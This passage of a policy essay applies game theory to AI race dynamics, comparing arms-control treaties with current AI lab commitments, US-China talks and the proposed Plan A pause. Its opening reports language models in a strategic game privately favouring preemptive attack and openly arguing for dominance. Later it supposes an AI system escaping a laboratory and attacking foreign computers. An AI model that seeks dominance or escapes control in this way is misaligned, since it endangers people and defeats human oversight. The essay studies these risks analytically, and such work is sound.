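In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), language models choose in each round whether to attack or do nothing, and a single attack immediately ends the game, much as a breakout might. Some of their private reasoning favors striking first as a precaution, and some favors keeping the peace because the game may continue. When the models can post public messages, they propose informal rules and point to their record of cooperation, but some openly argue for dominance or preemption.

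Role-playing games come closer to real politics. In Intelligence Rising, people play government leaders and company executives during the development of advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game's developers generally see tech firms race each other, stressing safety to governments but often neglecting it internally. These observations are weak evidence about how often agreements fail, because *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws its lessons from the judgments of the game's three senior facilitators. Players may also race because they expect a game about an AI race to include one.

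The race experiment's participants were individuals who could win a bonus of at most £5 in about 20 minutes. Governments and companies have far more at stake, as well as advisers and time to think, which might make them more careful. But they also have rivals they have distrusted for years and leaders who may gain personally from winning.

None of these experiments lets players pay for inspections or decide whether to join a treaty. Researchers could adapt the race experiment to test some of the theory more directly. Hiding each player's moves for two or three rounds would show how a detection lag affects restraint. Having a disaster wipe out both players' earnings would show whether people fear a shared danger more than a private one.

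## Do past treaties and present AI commitments meet the conditions?

Unlike the players in these experiments, governments can inspect each other and sign treaties, and they have done both, sometimes with rivals they expected to cheat. The three agreements below differ greatly in how much a cheater stood to gain and how likely the other parties were to notice.

| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Detection lag | Response | Outcome |
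|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet limits on long-range nuclear weapons (from 1972) | Small, since both sides kept thousands of warheads | Up to a few years | Protests, backed by the ability to build more | Limits in place for most of the time until 2026 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (from 1975) | A secret weapon that rivals had given up | About 14 years | Private pressure | Large secret Soviet program |
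| Montreal Protocol (from 1989) | Modest profits | About six years in one well-known case | Trade limits, aid and public pressure | Near-complete phase-out |

### Missiles that satellites could count

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers for their long-range missiles and limited their missile defenses. Each counted the other's silos and submarines from satellites, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide launchers from them. Neither allowed on-site inspections of these weapons until the START treaty of 1991.

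START allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. A hundred hidden warheads would have added less than 2% to that total, and the other side's submarines could still have destroyed the cheater. The victim of a violation therefore had years to respond. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the missile defense treaty didn't allow one. The unfinished radar couldn't have defended the country by itself. The United States protested, and in 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation.

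New START, the last treaty in this series, expired in February 2026. Its inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Half a century of limits is encouraging, but the two sides mostly limited what they could count. The 1972 agreement limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so both sides added more. A cap on AI chips would similarly leave developers free to improve their algorithms.

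AI differs most from nuclear weapons in that a small hidden advantage could grow. A slightly better AI model may speed up work on its successor, while a hundred extra warheads don't help a country build more. Missile silos also take a long time to build, but a company could need only days to switch a data center from serving customers to training a forbidden model.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

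The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the American government suspected otherwise but couldn't prove it. In 1989 a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and provided much better evidence. The British and American governments pressed Moscow privately, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

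If discovery takes 14 years on average, the chance of discovery is about 0.6% a month. In the earlier repeated game with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, deterring a cheater required a 5.3% chance of discovery each month, even if the other side was sure to punish the cheating. The convention provided neither that chance of discovery nor the punishment.

Without inspectors, honest members also couldn't prove that they were complying. Ken Alibek, one of the program's leaders, later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed that the United States had given up its own biological weapons, though it had ended its offensive program in 1969.

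Training a frontier AI model is easier to detect than biological weapons work, because it requires a large data center, while a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant. Research on algorithms is much easier to hide than training, so it is closer to the case of the Soviet biological weapons program.

### Trade limits and a slow problem

The Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Barrett credits its trade measures against outsiders with deterring free-riders. The treaty also has a fund that helps poorer countries pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations has joined.

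Some producers cheated anyway. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical used in foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell back. The six-year delay in detection did limited harm because ozone damage builds up slowly and the cheaters made only modest profits, but a delay that long in an AI agreement would probably be fatal.

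The protocol had two other advantages. Monitoring stations could detect the cheating by sampling the air, without factory inspections. And companies that gave up the banned chemicals could sell substitutes to the same customers. An AI company that has to test its models can still sell them afterwards, but one banned from building superintelligence has no close substitute to sell.

### When proof of compliance helps an attacker

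Most arms races have had no agreement to limit them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is monitoring. It has to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that a rival could use the information to attack. If reassuring the rival takes more information than the country can safely reveal, they can't agree, even if both would gain from having fewer weapons.

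Coe and Vaynman's three cases are Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. They calculate that these cases account for almost 40% of all arming worldwide over the past two centuries. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's government had destroyed most of its banned weapons but kept obstructing inspectors, which made it look guilty. It also had reason to fear that inspections would help the United States find and attack its leaders.

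Gan cites this argument in *Agreements Have a Clock*, but the paper's model counts only the resources used for monitoring, so the risk from exposure would be added to these. At the start of the pause, each country's payoff in the model is 0.64 higher than in a race, after subtracting the resources used for monitoring. If an attack would cut a country's payoff from 2.5 to 0.6, the country should refuse inspections that raise the chance of an attack by more than 34 percentage points. By month 18, its net gain from the pause is only 0.04, and it should refuse if inspections raise that chance by just over 2 points.

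AI inspections can reveal the locations of data centers, which are useful to a saboteur, and the details of how a lab trains its models, which are useful to a competitor. Revealing training details may be worse than any exposure in nuclear inspections, because an inspector who understands a training method can repeat it, while looking at a missile doesn't let an inspector acquire it. The trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets is therefore fairly mild for counting chips and severe for checking research.

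### What the current AI commitments require

The next table applies the same questions to AI commitments as of December 2026. Plan A is only a proposal.

| Commitment | Who is bound | What counts as defection | Who would detect it | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies | Not setting up controls and audits | Company staff, outside auditors, board committees | No set penalty |
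| Anthropic's promise to host evaluators | Anthropic | Denying them access | The evaluators | Probably public criticism |
| Employees' statement on pacing | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing |
| Company safety policies | Each company, by its own rules | Going ahead without the promised safeguards | Mostly the company itself | Criticism, and perhaps looser policies elsewhere |
| US-China talks | Neither country, on limits to development | Not defined | Nobody | Nothing set |
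| Plan A | The United States and China | Hidden chips or unaudited training | Inspectors and intelligence services | A renewed race or sabotage |

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's new official term for all AI.) According to Mascellino, the accord has four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee ensure that managers fix any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

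The accord doesn't limit speed, and in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan concludes that it wouldn't slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from speeding up. Audits could lead the labs to put more effort into safety. In Gan's model, if all three labs spent 25% of their computing power on safety research instead of 5%, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Under a common rule on capability research, the risk would be 4%.

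A rival would also learn little from the audits, since the auditors report to the company's own board. Trump called the accord morally binding and told the companies to police themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

The signatories disagree about what comes next. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the solution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text leaves room for later laws. The accord has outside assessors but no cap on risk, and adding one would matter. In a worked example by the AI Futures Project, outside assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government limits it, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, though those numbers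 are judgments.

The accord may well last because it requires so little. As with Barrett's treaties, its survival would be weak evidence that companies could keep to a more demanding agreement.

### Steps that one company can take alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei proposes three steps. Every frontier company would host outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The evaluators had started work by November, according to Amodei's second essay.

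This is one of the easiest current commitments to check, since evaluators would know at once if Anthropic shut them out. Amodei compares them to the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff. Their presence doesn't slow Anthropic down, but it would help an agreement in the later steps, when rivals would need somebody to confirm that the company was keeping to a speed limit.

The second step could backfire without the third. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan considers a leading country that restricts its own labs while a foreign follower keeps racing. One such restriction makes labs wait before using a new model for research, much like the 60 to 90 day delay that Amodei wants in law. The wait lowers the risk from the leading country's own AI but raises the risk for the world, because it slows the leader late in the takeoff and lets the follower catch up when AI is most dangerous.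 Spreading the delay over the whole takeoff avoids some of this added risk. The result comes from one set of assumptions, but it is a good reason to consider when a restriction takes effect as well as how long it lasts.

In the second essay, Amodei also makes a much larger promise, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can't observe what a company believes, so they couldn't tell whether it had broken this promise.

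### What the employees' statement can do

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signers from frontier AI companies by August 2, and the total later reached 1,386. The signers want these tools in case a slowdown becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026), but they don't ask for one now or promise to stop work.

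So nobody can defect from the statement. It is useful for changing what each company expects of the others. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote on *Pacing the Frontier* that he signed it because it helps create common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. If the companies are in a stag hunt, common knowledge could ease the doubts that lead them to race.

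OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, as thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios adds that OpenAI helped shape the wording. But the endorsement is weak evidence that either company would restrain itself, because a company that planned to race would also have been happy to support research into tools that might one day slow its competitors.

### Promises that depend on rivals

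A unilateral promise applies whatever others do, while a conditional promise applies only if others act in a certain way. Which one supports restraint better depends on the game.

Suppose companies A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 6 for racing alone, 4 for mutual restraint and 2 for mutual racing. If A promises to hold back whatever B does, B gets 6 by racing and 4 by holding back, so it races. If A promises to hold back only as long as B does, a B that races can expect only 2 per period once A has responded. This conditional promise works like grim trigger or tit-for-tat and can keep B from racing. In a stag hunt, where racing alone earns only 3, a believable unilateral promise is enough because it removes B's doubts about A.

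But if both companies race, neither has broken a conditional promise. Each can point to the other and loosen its own rules.

Several companies' policies have made their safeguards depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. The second racer reasons the same way when it joins in because most of the danger already exists. OpenAI's April 2025 framework let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

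These clauses can spread a retreat from one company to the next. Suppose each company has a 2% chance per month of loosening its policy, whether because of a real threat, a mistake or commercial pressure, and the others follow whenever one does. Restraint then lasts about 25 months on average with two companies, and less than nine with six.

OpenAI's conditions make a false alarm less likely to start this process. A clause would support restraint even better if it required an independent body to confirm what the rival had done, and required the company to restore its safeguards once the rival restored its own. Without a requirement to restore safeguards, a temporary lapse by one company can permanently lower the standard for all of them.

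Anthropic's early policy came closer to a unilateral promise. In 2023 the company said it would pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, with an exception for extreme emergencies. It dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026. In November, The Next Web reported that the organizers of a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" had cited this decision. Such criticism is the main penalty for abandoning a unilateral promise, and the prospect of it didn't prevent the change.

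The decision makes sense for a company that expects its rivals to race and doesn't want to be the only one holding back. Anthropic has since delayed training voluntarily, so it still exercised some restraint after dropping the promise. But rivals can more easily base their plans on a promise than on a decision the company makes afresh each time.

A company can also commit to yield under certain conditions. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the OpenAI Charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first, and to help it. This could end a race without a treaty. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, it requires low enmity, since OpenAI would have to regard the rival's victory as nearly as good as its own. OpenAI would also have to decide whether the rival was safety-conscious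 enough, and a company that wanted to keep racing could always decide that it wasn't.

Some executives say they would slow down if everyone else did. Because their companies are already racing, each can wait for the others to slow down first. A law or signed agreement with a common starting date would solve that problem if the executives mean what they say.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

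After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Axios reported that the two governments would also begin a dialogue on AI. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said AI should always remain under human control.

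Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement. Even a written version would be hard to verify, because a weapon looks the same from outside whether or not a person approves its targets.

None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. The hotline could still help a later agreement by reducing false alarms. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, a quick explanation might keep Beijing from treating the attack as deliberate. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before they first limited their missiles. Washington and Beijing have less time than that if superintelligence is only a few years away.

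### Does Plan A meet the conditions?

The AI Futures Project's Plan A goes much further than anything the US and Chinese governments have discussed. As Gan summarizes it, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, both countries declare their computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and developers train models only in audited clusters and make their research transparent. Fudenberg and Koh describe the group's work as an outline of cooperation backed by the threat of sabotage.

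The plan provides for inspectors, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacks, and a limit on development, which the White House Accord lacks. The countries would also have six years before the pause to test the inspections and learn how the other side behaves.

The length of the pause is a bigger problem. Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, but in Gan's main example, an agreement loses support after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. The example also begins at the start of the takeoff, when AI speeds up research much less than expert-level AI would. A cheater in 2035 might therefore need less time to break out than one in the example, though Gan's model doesn't cover progress beyond expert-level AI.

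Transparent research makes secret algorithms harder to develop, but it also lets the follower copy the leader faster. If the follower could copy twice as fast, it would catch up in about 8 months instead of 12, according to the constant-rate formula. Deterring the follower at the start of Gan's pause would then take 1.26 of the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperation, up from 0.86.

The agreement would also have to outlast the leaders who sign it. The United States will hold presidential elections in 2032 and 2036, and a new president may see less danger in AI or more value in winning. In 2002 the United States left the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after giving the required six months' notice. Withdrawing openly gives the other side more warning than cheating secretly, but it would still end the pause.

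Plan A therefore has most of the necessary parts, but they probably could not sustain a five-year pause. Shorter pauses, with a new decision at the end of each, would be easier to sustain. Freezing chip stocks during the pause would also help, because it would stop Gan's clock.

### Safety agreements and cartels

Unlike governments, companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking US antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. A pact to delay better AI models could look like such an agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* reports concern inside the labs that working together could attract antitrust scrutiny, and notes that Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance.

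Good intentions may not be a defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, which the society said would lead to unsafe work. The Court held that the society couldn't justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Companies may also agree to slow down for bad reasons. In 1969 the US government settled a case accusing the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls.

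In game theory, a safety agreement and a cartel look the same, since the same threats of future competition can sustain both. They differ in what the public gains. A joint delay may be well worth having if it prevents a catastrophe, but not if it only postpones cheaper or better products, even if companies use the same safety arguments for it.

Critics also worry about who would write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown that preserved everyone's position would suit it. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine, but the company's interest in such a slowdown is a good reason not to let the leading companies set the limits themselves.

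A law would solve most of the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a private deal. It could also set penalties, which companies would struggle to enforce themselves if a court considered their agreement illegal. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. It is harder to keep a law from protecting incumbents, because the largest developers can afford audits and evaluators much more easily than a new competitor can. The law should therefore apply only to models powerful enough to be dangerous. It should also restrict the leaders' unreleased systems. If it restricted only public releases, the leaders could keep improving their models in private while everyone else waited for permission to compete.
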